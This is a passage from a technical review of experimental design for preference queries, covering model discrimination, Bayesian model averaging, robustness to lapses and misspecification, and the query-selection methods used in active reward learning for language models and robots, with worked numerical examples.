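
Some studies have also tested these methods with real participants. Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung, in *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People*, found the method useful but had some difficulty implementing it. *Bayesian Rapid Optimal Adaptive Design (BROAD)* (2020) applies a related method to six theories of risky choice. Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning*, studied how people balance trying new options against repeating ones that have worked well. They made separate designs for telling three models apart and for estimating parameters, and found that both worked better than commonly used designs.

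Balietti, Klein and Riedl (2018), in *Fast Model-Selection through Adaptive Design of Experiments Maximizing Information Gain*, compared an optimised design with the judgement of experts. They used a two-player game in which only the first player knows which of two payoff tables applies. The experimenter sets the largest payoff, between 2 and 6, and the probability of the first table. The candidates were three models of behaviour. They scored each design by the divergence of one model's predictions from a mixture of the others. This score is related to mutual information but treats one model differently from the rest. The best design had a probability of 0.5 and a largest payoff just above 2.

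Balietti and colleagues then asked 811 researchers to suggest a design, and 55 completed the survey. The most common suggestion had the same probability but a payoff of 6, which would be more expensive and less informative. When the team ran five designs online, the models' likelihoods differed most at payoffs of 2 and 3.33.

The results also suggested that the original list of three models was incomplete, because the best-fitting model differed between experimental designs. The model in which players find the game's equilibrium fitted best overall, but at a payoff of 6 a model in which players learn from their opponents' past moves fitted better. Balietti and colleagues then added a fourth model, a simple form of reinforcement learning, which explained the data better than any of the original three.

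### Combining discrimination with estimation

Most people who choose preference queries mainly want to learn the reward weights and test the response model only as a secondary aim. Dette and Titoff found that T-optimal designs often have too few distinct points to estimate all the parameters of the larger model, so an experimenter could learn that the larger model is right but be unable to fit it.

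Sometimes a designer can fix this without giving up T-optimality. In the example with the cubic curve, many T-optimal designs use the same four points, with shares of p − 1/6, p, 2/3 − p and 1/2 − p, where p can be anything from 1/6 to 1/2. At either extreme, one share is zero and the remaining three points can't determine the four parameters of a cubic. At p = 1/3, the shares are 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6, and the design's D-efficiency for the cubic is 0.93. Dette and Titoff suggest using the freedom to choose p in this way. The usual search algorithm finds only a three-point design, so the designer has to look for the better one deliberately.

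When the two aims conflict, the designer can use a compound criterion:

κ log(discrimination efficiency) + (1 − κ) log(estimation efficiency)

Discrimination efficiency is the divergence left after refitting, divided by the largest such divergence any design achieves. The weight κ runs from 0, where only estimation counts, to 1, where only discrimination counts. The next table applies this to lapses. Estimation efficiency is measured under the plain logistic model with a weight of 1.

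| Design | Queries to match 100 at x = 2.4, if nobody lapses | Queries for a ratio of 20 to 1, if the lapse rate is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| κ = 1: 57% at 2 and 43% at 6 | 159 | about 220 |
| κ = ½: 67% at 2.1 and 33% at 6 | 139 | about 230 |
| Fewer easy questions: 80% at 2.2 and 20% at 6 | 120 | about 320 |
| κ = 0: all at 2.4 | 100 | never reached |

Estimation needs 20 fewer queries per hundred at κ = ½ than at κ = 1, and the test is barely weaker. Checking for lapses by placing 20% of the queries at x = 6 takes 20 extra queries per hundred. The equal-weight compromise design at x = 1.38 takes 44 extra when people answer logistically with a weight of 1, but it protects against a different problem, a wrong guess about the weight.

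The conflict nearly disappears if the analyst plans to estimate the lapse rate anyway. When the lapse rate is 0.1, the best design for estimating the weight while also estimating the lapse rate puts about 73% of the queries at x = 1.6 and 27% at x = 6. The KL-optimal design needs only 15% more queries to estimate the weight with the same precision.

Information gain can also combine the two aims, because the joint gain about the model and its parameters equals the gain about the model plus the average gain about the parameters once the model is known. Aushev and colleagues' own method approximates this joint gain. The designer doesn't have to choose κ, but the sum counts a bit about the model and a bit about the weights equally. In the lapse example, a query at x = 6 gives about 0.014 bits about the model, while the eleventh query at x = 2.4 gives about 0.07 bits about the weight. A system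 that maximises the sum would therefore ask roughly forty questions at moderate differences before it started checking for lapses. If someone had time for only thirty questions, the system would never check them for lapses unless the designer gave more weight to the gain about the model.

### What pairs cannot settle

Pairs of options are enough to detect lapses, interactions between features and differences between the theories of risky choice, but they can't distinguish utility models from random regret models, which give identical probabilities for any pair.

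A single question with three options can separate the logistic model from a regret model. In Chorus's example of the compromise effect, the middle option scores halfway between the other two on both attributes, so the logistic model can't give it more than a third of the choices, whatever the weights. If people follow the pure regret model with weights of 1, the divergence left after refitting the logistic model is 0.030, and about 100 answers give a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 in favour of the regret model. Under Chorus's smoother regret model, people favour the middle option less strongly, and reaching the same ratio takes about 820 answers.

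Some rival models can be told apart only by asking both pairs and triples. In the commuting example, people choose the bicycle half the time whether there is one bus or two identical ones. A logistic model can fit either kind of query alone, but not both. If it matches the triples by giving the bicycle a higher reward, it predicts that 67% of people prefer the bicycle to a single bus. When half the queries are pairs and half are triples, the best logistic fit predicts a bicycle share of 59% in the pairs and 41% in the triples. Reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 against the logistic model then takes about 200 queries.

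### Whether the questions change how people decide

All these calculations assume that a person follows the same response model whatever the system asks. A 2018 pilot with 106 people, by van Cranenburgh, Rose and Chorus, gave preliminary evidence against this. People seemed more likely to follow whichever model, regret minimisation or utility maximisation, the researchers had optimised the questions for.

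Van Cranenburgh and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale in the German survey on coastal protection, which asked 3,579 people 12 questions each. Every question offered two new sets of measures, such as higher dykes or wider beaches, and the option of keeping things as they were. For each of two coasts, they randomly assigned people to a design optimised for utility or to one optimised for an equal mixture of utility and regret. They then fitted a utility model and a flexible regret model to each of the four groups.

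Van Cranenburgh and colleagues found no evidence that the design's assumed rule changes how people decide. The regret model improved the log-likelihood by 2 and 0 units in the two utility designs and by 8 and 1 units in the two mixed designs. Their slides for a talk about the study list a gain of 4 instead of 8 and a loss of 2 instead of a gain of 1, so the 8 is weak evidence of an effect. A properly fitted flexible regret model can't do worse than the utility model, because it includes that model as a limiting case. Differences this small may therefore come from the fitting software.

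The fitted weights did depend on the design. The weight on cost was 28% smaller with the mixed design on the Baltic coast and 22% smaller on the North Sea coast. On the Baltic coast, the weight on dyke height also more than doubled, so people's estimated willingness to pay for higher dykes was about three times as high, although that estimate is imprecise. Van Cranenburgh and colleagues find this unsettling. The design may have changed people's decisions in some way other than their choice of rule. But the weights would also differ if people's behaviour didn't change and the fitted models were wrong, because the weights of a wrong model depend on which questions people are asked.

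Individual questions gave clearer evidence. Van Cranenburgh and colleagues repeatedly split each person's answers at random into two halves, fitted a utility model to one half and a pure regret model to the other, and recorded which questions improved the total fit when they landed in the utility half. After 25,000 splits per group, answers to some questions consistently fitted one rule better than the other. The correlation between the patterns on the two coasts was 0.54 for the utility design and 0.29 for the mixed design. Assigning the most clear-cut questions to their better-fitting rule raised the log-likelihood by about 13 units on average in the utility designs and 3.5 in the mixed ones, out of totals above 10,000. The effect is therefore real but modest, and the researchers couldn't find any feature these questions shared.

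A third decision rule that was not included could also produce this pattern, as they acknowledge. Under either explanation, a design that uses only a few questions to distinguish utility from regret could reach a different conclusion depending on which questions the designer picked. Using several different triples instead of repeating the most informative one would reduce that risk but require a few more queries.

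## Averaging over response models as the answers arrive

A compound criterion keeps each response model's weight fixed throughout the queries. An adaptive system can instead revise those weights after each answer, just as it revises the reward weights. This method, called Bayesian model averaging, assigns each response model a probability and weights its conclusions by that probability.

### The procedure

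Moffat, Hainy and colleagues (2019), in *Sequential Experimental Design for Predator-Prey Functional Response Experiments*, set out the method for ecologists who give a predator a chosen number of prey and count how many it eats. For preference queries, the steps are:

1. Give each response model m a probability P(m), and give the reward weights w a prior p(w|m) under each model.
2. For every candidate query, predict the answer under each model by averaging over that model's weights, which gives P(y|m). Then average over the models: P(y) = Σₘ P(m) P(y|m).
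3. Score every candidate query, usually by expected information gain, and ask the one with the highest score.
4. Update the weights within each model by multiplying p(w|m) by P(y|m,w) and dividing by P(y|m). Update the models by multiplying P(m) by P(y|m) and dividing by P(y).
5. Stop, or return to step 2 with the updated probabilities.

Moffat and colleagues stop after a set number of experiments or when the estimates are precise enough. When the aim is to find the right model, the system can continue until one model's probability is close to 1. *Design of Experiments for Model Discrimination Hybridising Analytical and Data-Driven Approaches* (2018) describes that rule and the alternative of continuing until only one model passes a chi-squared test of fit.

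The probability of the true model can fall for a while as data arrive. In a short demonstration by Moffat and colleagues with four candidate models, it rose from 25% to 45% and then 62% over the first two experiments, then fell to 52% and 47% over the next two. Someone learning a reward function will usually do better to stop once the reward weights, averaged over the models, are precise enough to rank the options that matter, rather than wait for one model to become highly probable.

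### One answer worked by hand

The four combinations from the earlier example fall into two response models, the plain logistic model and one with a lapse rate of 0.1. Each model allows a weight of 1 or 2, and all four combinations start with a probability of 0.25. The system asks a query at x = 2.4, and the person picks the worse option.

| Response model | Weight | Prior | Chance of this answer | Product | Posterior |
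|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.0208 | 0.30 |
| Logistic | 2 | 0.25 | 0.008 | 0.0020 | 0.03 |
| Lapses | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0312 | 0.46 |
| Lapses | 2 | 0.25 | 0.057 | 0.0143 | 0.21 |

The products add up to P(y) = 0.0684, and dividing each product by this sum gives the last column. The probability of the lapse model rises from 0.50 to 0.67. The probability that the weight is 1 rises to 0.76 overall. It rises to 0.91 under the logistic model, because someone with a weight of 2 would almost never make this mistake, but only to 0.69 under the lapse model, because the mistake may have been a lapse.

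If the person had picked the better option, the probability of lapses would have fallen only to 0.49. Most answers are unsurprising and barely change the model probabilities.

### Information about the model and about the weights

The system now has to choose its next query, and the choice depends on what it is trying to learn. With H for entropy, the total information that an answer gives about the model and the weights together is

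total = H(y) − average of H(y|m,w)

Adding and subtracting the average of H(y|m) splits this into two parts:

total = [H(y) − Σₘ P(m) H(y|m)] + Σₘ P(m) [H(y|m) − average over w of H(y|m,w)]

The first bracket is the expected information about which model is right. The rest is the expected information about the weights under each model, averaged over the models. In 1975 Borth proposed maximising the total and called this the total entropy criterion. *Rotating Stars and Revolving Planets* (2011), which derives essentially the same criterion for astronomy, notes that it then went unused for decades, presumably because the calculations were hard. The criterion is appealing because it balances the two parts automatically. Once one model is nearly certain, the first bracket is close to zero, and queries are chosen almost entirely for what they reveal about the weights.

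Someone who cares only about the reward function can leave the model out of the score:

information about the weights = H(y) − average over w of H(y|w)

Here H(y|w) comes from averaging the answer's probability over the response models still plausible for that w. Statisticians would call the model a nuisance parameter because it affects the data but isn't what the experimenter wants to know. The total expected information from an answer equals the expected information about the weights plus the expected information about the model once the weights are known.

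After the mistake at x = 2.4, the two criteria disagree about the next query. The options can again differ by at most 6.

| Next query | About the model | About the weights, given the model | Total | About the weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1.4 | 0.0000 bits | 0.0151 bits | 0.0151 bits | 0.0139 bits |
| x = 6 | 0.0165 bits | 0.0001 bits | 0.0166 bits | 0.0005 bits |

The total entropy criterion selects the easy question at x = 6, which tests for lapses. The weights-only criterion rates x = 1.4 better than x = 6 by a factor of nearly thirty.

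The 0.0005-bit entry is small, but the earlier mistake makes it larger than the 0.0001 bits beside it. If the person also slips at x = 6, the first mistake was more likely a lapse, so it is weaker evidence about the weight. Information about the model therefore does raise a query's score under the weights-only criterion, to the extent that it changes how the system interprets earlier answers.

This effect grows with the data. After very many questions at x = 2.4, only the logistic model with a weight of 0.81 and the lapsing model with a weight of 1 remain plausible. Identifying the model then also determines the weight, so a query at x = 6 scores the same 0.014 bits under both criteria.

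The weights-only criterion is closer to the aim of reward learning, because it gives no credit for telling models apart when doing so leaves the reward function unchanged. But it requires the weights to mean the same thing in every model, and with three options they mean different things in utility and regret models. It also undervalues an early test for lapses if the system looks only one question ahead, since the benefit comes later. *Rotating Stars and Revolving Planets* notes that looking further ahead typically improves designs much more for choosing a model than for estimating parameters.

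### Computing the averages

With several features, the system can't list every weight vector. Moffat and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo, which represents each model's distribution by a set of sampled parameter vectors, called particles, each with an importance. After each answer, the system multiplies each particle's importance by the probability of that answer under the particle's parameters. The sum of these products estimates P(y|m), so the model's new probability needs no separate calculation. The hand calculation above uses the same method with two particles per model.

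After many answers, a few particles have nearly all the weight. The software then resamples, copying the heavily weighted particles and dropping the others, and moves the copies slightly so that they aren't identical.

Scoring a query takes little computation when answers are yes or no, because each average over answers has only two terms. With two models, 1,000 particles each and 500 candidate queries, choosing a question takes a million evaluations of the response formula, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

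A popular shortcut, choosing the measurement whose outcome is most uncertain, doesn't carry over to preference queries. *Bayesian Experimental Design for Symbolic Discovery* (Clarkson, Cornelio and colleagues, 2022) tests it on three candidate formulas for an energy equation from physics. With little noise, the correct formula's average probability reached one after twelve measurements. The shortcut is valid when every measurement has the same amount of noise. Even then, it maximises the total information about the model and its parameters, not the information about the model alone as Clarkson and colleagues state, because part of the uncertainty about the outcome comes from the unknown parameters. In a preference query, the noise depends on the reward gap between the options, so the shortcut would favour comparing two identical options.

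### Sensitivity to the prior

The prior on the weights within each model can matter more than the starting probabilities of the models, which designers tend to worry about. Suppose both models start at 0.5, the first query is at x = 6, and the person picks the worse option. If the weight can be 1 or 2, the probability of the lapse model rises to 0.98. If the weight can be 0.5, 1 or 2, with equal probability, the same answer raises it only to 0.80, because a logistic responder with a weight of 0.5 would make this mistake about once in 21 such questions.

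Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2023), in *Knowing what to know*, studied what happens in adaptive experiments when the prior doesn't match the people taking part. These experiments use the prior both to interpret the answers and to choose the questions. In their simulations, adaptive selection estimated parameters better than other design methods, even with a misleading prior. When the aim was to select a model, a misleading prior could favour the wrong one, and adaptive selection made this worse.

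Their explanation is that a particular parameter value always makes the same prediction for a given question, but a model's prediction is an average over its parameter values, so it depends on the prior and shifts as the data come in. A good model with a poor prior on its weights therefore predicts poorly at first, and the system counts those early predictions against it.

The lapse example shows how adaptive selection makes this worse. Suppose a person never lapses and has a weight of 0.5, but the prior allows only weights of 1 and 2. The person makes more mistakes than the logistic model predicts with either weight, so the evidence favours the lapse model, which is wrong. The odds for it reach 20 to 1 after about 140 answers if every question is at x = 1.4, but after about 31 if every question is at x = 6, where a system looking for lapses would ask.

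A designer can guard against this by making the prior on the weights wide enough to include people who answer much less consistently than expected, and by rerunning the analysis with a different prior before trusting a model probability.

### Switching between the optimal designs

Ai, Dette and colleagues (2023), in *A reinforced learning approach to optimal design under model uncertainty*, avoid averaging. Their method starts from the locally optimal design for each candidate model and tries to learn which of these designs to use. The experiment runs in stages:

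1. For each model, the software keeps a count of the stages that selected it and the stages that rejected it. It draws a random number from a beta distribution based on those counts, and picks the model with the highest draw. This is Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance trying options against using the best one so far.
2. It spends most of the stage's measurements on that model's optimal design and the rest on a uniform design, so that every model can be estimated. The uniform share shrinks each time the same design comes up again.
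3. It fits all the models to the data from this stage alone, selects one with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, and updates the counts.

Ai and colleagues proved that the efficiency of the combined design approaches 1 as the number of stages grows. The method is therefore meant to match the design an experimenter would have used if they had known the true model from the start. A compound or maximin design generally can't do this, because it remains a compromise no matter how much data arrives.

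The guarantee assumes that the true model is on the list. It also assumes that, whichever design a stage uses, the stage selects the true model with a probability above some threshold and each wrong model with a probability below it, by a fixed margin. Finally, it assumes a good guess of the parameters, because the designs are only locally optimal.

The proved bound is weak for a finite number of stages. If there are three models and the right one is picked at each stage more than 90% of the time, the bound guarantees an efficiency of 0.8 only after about 2,200 stages. After ten stages, the bound is below zero.

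Actual performance was much better. Ai and colleagues simulated a dose-response study with three candidate curves and ten stages of 15 measurements. When the signal was strong, efficiency was close to 1 whichever curve was true. Efficiency was somewhat lower with a weaker signal, but still higher than with a compound design, a uniform design and two other alternatives.

These assumptions would fit preference queries poorly. Even the best design for detecting a lapse rate of 0.1 needs about 220 answers to reach odds of 20 to 1, so a stage of 15 answers would select a model almost at random. The weights are also uncertain, and designing for a weight of 1 when the true weight is 2 gives an efficiency of 0.42 even with the right response model. Treating each combination of weight and response model as a separate candidate would help with the uncertainty about weights, but it would make the candidates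 harder to tell apart.

### When every listed model is wrong

Even if none of the listed models is right, the probability of one of them usually approaches 1 as answers accumulate. This is the model whose best fit has the smallest average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true answer probabilities. That average depends on which queries the system asks, so a different set of queries can lead to a different model.

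Suppose a person lapses on 4% of questions, but the list contains only lapse rates of 0% and 10%. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the weight is known to be 1.

| All queries at | Person picks the worse option | Logistic model predicts | Lapse model predicts | Winner | Answers for odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2.4 | 10.0% | 8.3% | 12.5% | Logistic | about 2,300 |
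| x = 6 | 2.2% | 0.2% | 5.2% | Lapses | about 160 |

The favored response model changes near x = 4. A system that chooses questions mainly to learn weights asks ones with moderate reward gaps, so its posterior would slowly converge on the model in which the person never lapses. If it chose questions to identify the response model, it would ask easy ones, and its posterior would quickly converge on the model in which the person lapses on a tenth of them.

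This error would show up in a test of fit but not in the model probabilities. After 500 answers at x = 6, the odds would typically favour the lapse model by several thousand to one. But the person would have made about 11 mistakes, compared with 26 expected under the lapse model and one under the logistic model, and a chi-squared test would reject both. The designer could then estimate the lapse rate instead of fixing it in advance, so that the model would include the true value.

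### Asking questions that resemble later use

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, analyse how a wrong model and a selective choice of data combine to produce prediction errors. Let f\* be the truth, f̄ the best approximation that the model can reach for the inputs it will face later, and f̂ the fit to the data collected. Then the average squared error over those later inputs is

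average (f̄ − f\*)² + average (f̂ − f̄)² + 2 · average (f̄ − f\*)(f̂ − f̄)

The first term measures the error of the model's best approximation, and no choice of data changes it. The second measures how far the fitted model is from that best approximation. The third, which Tang and colleagues call error amplification or de-amplification, is positive when these two errors tend to point the same way and negative when they partly cancel.

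One of their experiments shows how large the second term can be. The true curve is 1 + 2x − 0.5x², the analyst fits a straight line, and later inputs are spread evenly between −4 and 4. Measurements at the two ends are the most informative about a straight line, so selecting data by expected information gain puts all the measurements there. The first term is then 5.7 and the second is 28.4, which makes the error six times as large as it has to be. Spreading the measurements evenly would bring the second term close to zero.

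Tang and colleagues propose two new scores for choosing data:

R-I = information gain × (1 − λ · mismatch after the query / mismatch before it)

R-IDeA = R-I × sigmoid((|f̂ − g| − τ) / κ)

The mismatch measures how much the chosen inputs differ from the later ones. The function g is an alternative fit, which the software trains to match the data while differing from the current fit, f̂. The sigmoid is the logistic function, so R-IDeA favours inputs where f̂ and g differ by more than τ.

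They justify the sigmoid with a theorem that wherever f̂ is far enough from f̄, the two errors have the same sign, so new data there would help. The proof ignores the signs of the errors, and the theorem isn't true in general. If the truth at some input is 0, the best approximation gives 1 and the current fit gives −9, then f̂ and f̄ are 10 apart but the errors have opposite signs. R-IDeA is therefore better understood as a rule of thumb for choosing queries where two plausible fits disagree.

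Even so, in their experiments with the wrong model, R-IDeA had the lowest prediction error in all three tests: the curve, a search for two sound sources and a study of drug concentrations. R-I also did better than ordinary information gain and random selection on the curve. When the analyst fitted the right model to the curve, all the methods ended with similar errors.

In the test with the curve, though, R-IDeA's lead must come from a smaller second term rather than from de-amplification of the later errors. The third term is zero for any straight line the analyst might fit, because the errors of the best straight line cancel out against every other straight line. In the other two tests, R-IDeA chose the least representative data of all the methods and still predicted best, so matching the later inputs evidently doesn't fully explain its lead. With a more strongly curved truth and a low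 value of λ, both new scores did worse than random selection.

None of these tests used preference queries, but the idea of representative questions applies to them directly. A robot's designer often knows roughly which movements the robot will choose between, and so can ask more questions about pairs like those. This could also help with Du and colleagues' biased language-model judges, whose errors may cancel only over the whole pool of comparisons.

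### Updating more cautiously

Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, change how the system learns from an answer. Instead of multiplying the prior by the probability of the answer, they use

posterior ∝ prior · exp(−ω · loss)

where the loss measures how badly a set of weights predicted the answer, and ω, the learning rate, sets how much each answer counts. If the loss is minus the log-probability of the answer and ω is 1, this is Bayes' rule. With the same loss and an ω below 1, it is the cautious update from Abdulsamad and colleagues' worst-case analysis.

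Barlas and colleagues choose queries by the Gibbs expected information gain, which is

Σ_y v(y) · KL(posterior after y ‖ prior)

The factor v(y) is proportional to the average of exp(−ω · loss) over the prior, and the factors sum to one. Answers that fit the model badly under every plausible setting of the weights therefore count for less, both when the system chooses a query and when it learns from the answer.

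In the example where the weight is either +1 or −1, setting ω to 0.5 has the same effect as halving the reward gap. The gain falls from 0.59 to 0.22 bits at x = 2.4 and from 0.94 to 0.61 bits at x = 5. When ω is zero, the system learns nothing, so every query scores zero.

One of the four test problems is a preference task. A simulated person compares two baskets, each containing amounts of three goods, and rates the strength of the preference from 0 to 1. The system asks ten such questions with ω = 0.6. The table below gives the prediction error, averaged over 50 runs. In the second column of results, 40% of the answers are corrupted, and in the third, the answers are much noisier than the model assumes.

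| Choice of queries | Update | Right model | Corrupted answers | Wrong noise level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary information gain | Bayes' rule | 0.144 | 0.205 | 0.346 |
| Gibbs information gain | Cautious | 0.139 | 0.150 | 0.322 |
| Ordinary information gain | Cautious | 0.169 | 0.189 | 0.354 |
| Random | Cautious | 0.131 | 0.155 | 0.354 |

The standard errors range from about 0.01 to 0.03, so most differences within a column are within the noise. The clearest result is that the full Gibbs method's error was about a quarter lower than the ordinary Bayesian method's when answers were corrupted. But random questions with cautious updating did about as well, so the experiment gives little evidence that choosing queries by Gibbs gain is better than choosing them at random. Ordinary information gain with cautious updating did worse than random questions with cautious updating when the model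 was right, and probably also when answers were corrupted.

Cautious methods can also do badly when the model is right. In a study of drug concentrations with only five measurements, Barlas and colleagues measured the distance between the predicted and true distributions of outcomes. With the right model, the distance was 0.35 for their preferred Gibbs method and 0.11 for the ordinary method. With half the measurements corrupted, it was 0.37 for the Gibbs method and 0.52 for the ordinary one. This Gibbs method uses a loss that largely ignores outliers but requires a derivative with respect to the answer, so it can't handle yes-or-no answers. They also note that few methods exist for choosing ω before any data arrive.

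Barlas and colleagues also tested R-IDeA on a straight-line regression with corrupted measurements, where it did worse than ordinary information gain (a distance of 0.72 compared with 0.55). Tang and colleagues mostly tested models with the wrong shape, whereas Barlas and colleagues tested outliers and wrong noise levels, so their results don't contradict each other. In preference queries, a missing interaction between features gives the model the wrong shape, and lapses are more like outliers, so the two methods address different problems.

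Reducing ω makes the system less confident in a wrong model, but it doesn't change which weights fit the answers best. In the lapse example, the plain logistic fit at x = 2.4 still approaches 0.81 instead of 1, but more slowly and with wider error bars.

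## Which of these methods active reward learning uses

Researchers in active reward learning have widely adopted two criteria from experimental design, mostly using D-optimality for language models and expected information gain for robots. In nearly every case they compute the criterion under the logistic model alone. *A Markovian Formalism for Active Querying* (2023) notes that most of the active learning literature assumes this model. Researchers have rarely used criteria built for several response models at once, though a few methods come close.

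### D-optimal comparisons for language models

Developers of language models usually have far more pairs of replies than people can compare. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, describe typical datasets with 1,000 to 100,000 prompts and up to a few dozen replies to each. They choose every comparison before anyone answers, because waiting for each answer before picking the next pair is impractical. Each pair i enters the calculation as a feature difference xᵢ, taken from a network's internal representation of the two replies. Software then finds the shares ξᵢ that maximise

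log det Σᵢ ξᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ

This is the D-optimal criterion without the factor p(1 − p).

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) applies the same criterion to queries in which a person ranks several answers. It assumes that the person picks the best answer by the logistic formula for several options, then the best of the rest, and so on. Because the factor depends on the unknown weights, the paper replaces it with a fixed lower bound.

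Both groups assume that the weight vector and each reply's feature vector have a length of at most 1, which limits how much efficiency this simplification can lose. No reward gap can then exceed 2, so p(1 − p) stays between 0.105 and 0.25. For pairs, the D-efficiency under the logistic model is therefore at least 0.105/0.25 = 0.42, which means at most 2.4 times as many queries as the best design. But the assumption also implies that people pick the better of two replies at most 88% of the time. In the one-weight example, where the weight is 1 and the options can differ by up to 6, the simplified criterion would put every query at x = 6, which takes about five times as many queries as x = 2.4.

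Without the factor, the choice of comparisons no longer depends on the response curve, so a designer who assumed the probit model would choose the same ones. This gives only limited protection against a wrong response model, because the simplified criterion favours large differences, where lapses distort the estimated weights most, and the analyst still fits the logistic model to the answers.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested their method on questions from two public datasets, using simulated people who answered according to the ranking formula that the method assumes. On one dataset, the method needed 150 answers to rank replies as accurately as the closest competing method did with 500. On the other, it needed 300, compared with 1,000 for the closest competitor. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried a more adaptive design, but found no benefit from it for pairs.

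Other researchers have since used both versions of the criterion. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines the simplified version with randomised exploration. Shen and colleagues keep the factor p(1 − p) and apply the criterion to the last layer of a reward model.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, keep the factor but change the aim. They want to know which reply in each pair is better, so they choose the design that minimises the largest value, over all pairs, of

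(standard error of the reward gap) / |reward gap|

Suppose one pair of replies has an estimated gap of 2 with a standard error of 0.6, and another has a gap of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.3. A design that reduces the largest standard error would choose queries to refine the estimate for the first pair, although there is little doubt about which of its replies is better. Zhao and Jun's design would instead refine the estimate for the second pair, whose replies are nearly tied.

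Their framework allows a logistic, probit or linear response curve, but the designer has to pick one, and the theory assumes that this curve gives the true answer probabilities for some setting of the weights.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes a selection rule that doesn't use a determinant. The system keeps an approximate Gaussian distribution over reward models and uses it to draw a score for each reply. The reply with the highest score becomes one option. The other is either another strong reply or the one whose chance of winning is most uncertain.

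### Information gain in robotics

The usual response model in robotics fixes the scale as well as the logistic form. Bıyık and colleagues' standard model has no scale parameter for the reward gap. They rescale the features to unit variance and give every simulated user a weight vector of length 1, and these choices determine how consistently the users answer.

*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) limits the length of the weight vector to 1 because multiplying all the weights by a positive number doesn't change which option is better. However, the length also affects how often a person with noisy answers picks the better option. With this limit, if the feature difference between two options has length 2, the model never gives the better option a probability above 88%, however careful the person is.

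Their method chooses several queries at once, using a random selection rule that favours queries that are both informative and different from one another. To speed up the sampling of weights, it also replaces the logistic probability of an answer with

min(1, exp(reward gap in favour of the chosen option))

Any weights that predicted the answer get the maximum score of 1, even if they predicted it narrowly. Making the weights larger therefore never raises their score when the prediction is right, but lowers it when the prediction is wrong. The sampled weights can show which features matter more, but they are a poor guide to how consistently the person answers.

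Information gain (mutual information) is still the standard baseline. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports a simulation in which random selection needed 958 queries to reduce the share of wrongly predicted preferences to 10%. Information gain needed 563, and a new rule called boundary lookahead, which does better on hard comparisons, needed 413.

Information gain is harder to compute for neural reward models, because it requires samples from a distribution over a very large number of weights. Researchers have usually trained several networks instead and asked about the pair on which the networks disagree most.

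Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, describe the network's weights with a much shorter list of numbers z:

network weights = A z + θ\*

Here θ\* comes from a short initial training run, and the matrix A contains the main directions in which the weights moved during that run. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an unknown quantity from noisy measurements, updates a Gaussian distribution over z. The system draws samples of z, turns each into a complete network and computes the information gain under the logistic model.

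The filter treats an answer as the logistic probability plus Gaussian noise with a preset variance. This approximation happens to give some protection against lapses on easy questions. Suppose the estimated weight is 1 and its distribution is already narrow. Under the ordinary logistic update, a mistake at x = 6 moves the estimate 2.7 times as far as a mistake at x = 2.4. Under the filter, with the same preset variance at both points, the mistake at x = 6 moves the estimate only about an eleventh as far as the one at x = 2.4.

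### Response models with unknown parameters

In an appendix, Bıyık and colleagues come close to averaging over response models. They let people answer "about equal" and assume that people give this answer more often when they need a larger difference δ to tell two options apart. At δ = 1, someone says "about equal" 46% of the time when the two options are identical and 17% of the time when their rewards differ by 2.4.

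When δ is unknown, Bıyık and colleagues compute a query's information about the weights as if δ were known, then average the result over the plausible values of δ. This score doesn't count information about δ itself, even if learning δ would change how the system interprets earlier answers. They also propose a score that takes less computation, the total information about the weights and δ together, which is the total entropy criterion applied to an unknown parameter. In simulations with 100 users, the "about equal" option still sped up learning when the system had to learn δ from the answers.

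They note that the scale parameter β could be treated the same way. This would be Bayesian averaging over response models, though all the models would come from one logistic family. The mathematics would be the same if the lapse rate were another unknown parameter, but they don't consider lapses. They acknowledge that the method is limited by the accuracy of its response model, and want future systems to learn that model for each user.

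Existing software would make this fairly easy to try. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes a method that works with any response model and tests it with several. *APReL* (2021), a software library for active reward learning, lets users supply their own response model. Neither source describes choosing queries for several response models at once.

### Annotators with different reliability

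Other researchers let β vary between people. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) chooses which person to ask by the expected value of the answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the comparison and the annotator together. Each annotator has a separate β for each subject, such as law or music, and the information from one answer is

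β² p(1 − p) · x xᵀ

where p is the logistic probability for a reward gap of β w·x. Their method picks the combinations of comparison and annotator that maximise the determinant.

A less reliable annotator is sometimes the better one to ask. With a weight of 1 and a feature difference of 4, an annotator with β = 1 provides 0.283 units of information, while one with β = 0.6 provides 0.439. The more reliable annotator would almost always give the expected answer, so the answer provides less information about the size of the weight.

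This calculation depends on knowing β. The main theory treats every β as known, and Liu and colleagues suggest estimating any unknown values from earlier answers. If the system assumes β = 1 for someone whose true value is 0.5, it learns weights half as large as it should from that person's answers. If that person answers all the law questions, the system will give too little weight to features that matter mainly in law, relative to the others. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that using the right β when choosing queries can matter a great deal.

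Separate values of β also don't account for lapses, which shrink the fitted weight more at large feature differences than at small ones.

### People who attend to only some features

Merker and colleagues change the response model itself. They give each feature its own β in each query, so the probability of picking A depends on

Σₗ βₗ wₗ xₗ

The robot tells the person which features it is uncertain about and asks them to focus on those. It then sets β to zero for all the other features. This assumes that the person ignores them completely, and the robot never checks that assumption against the answers.

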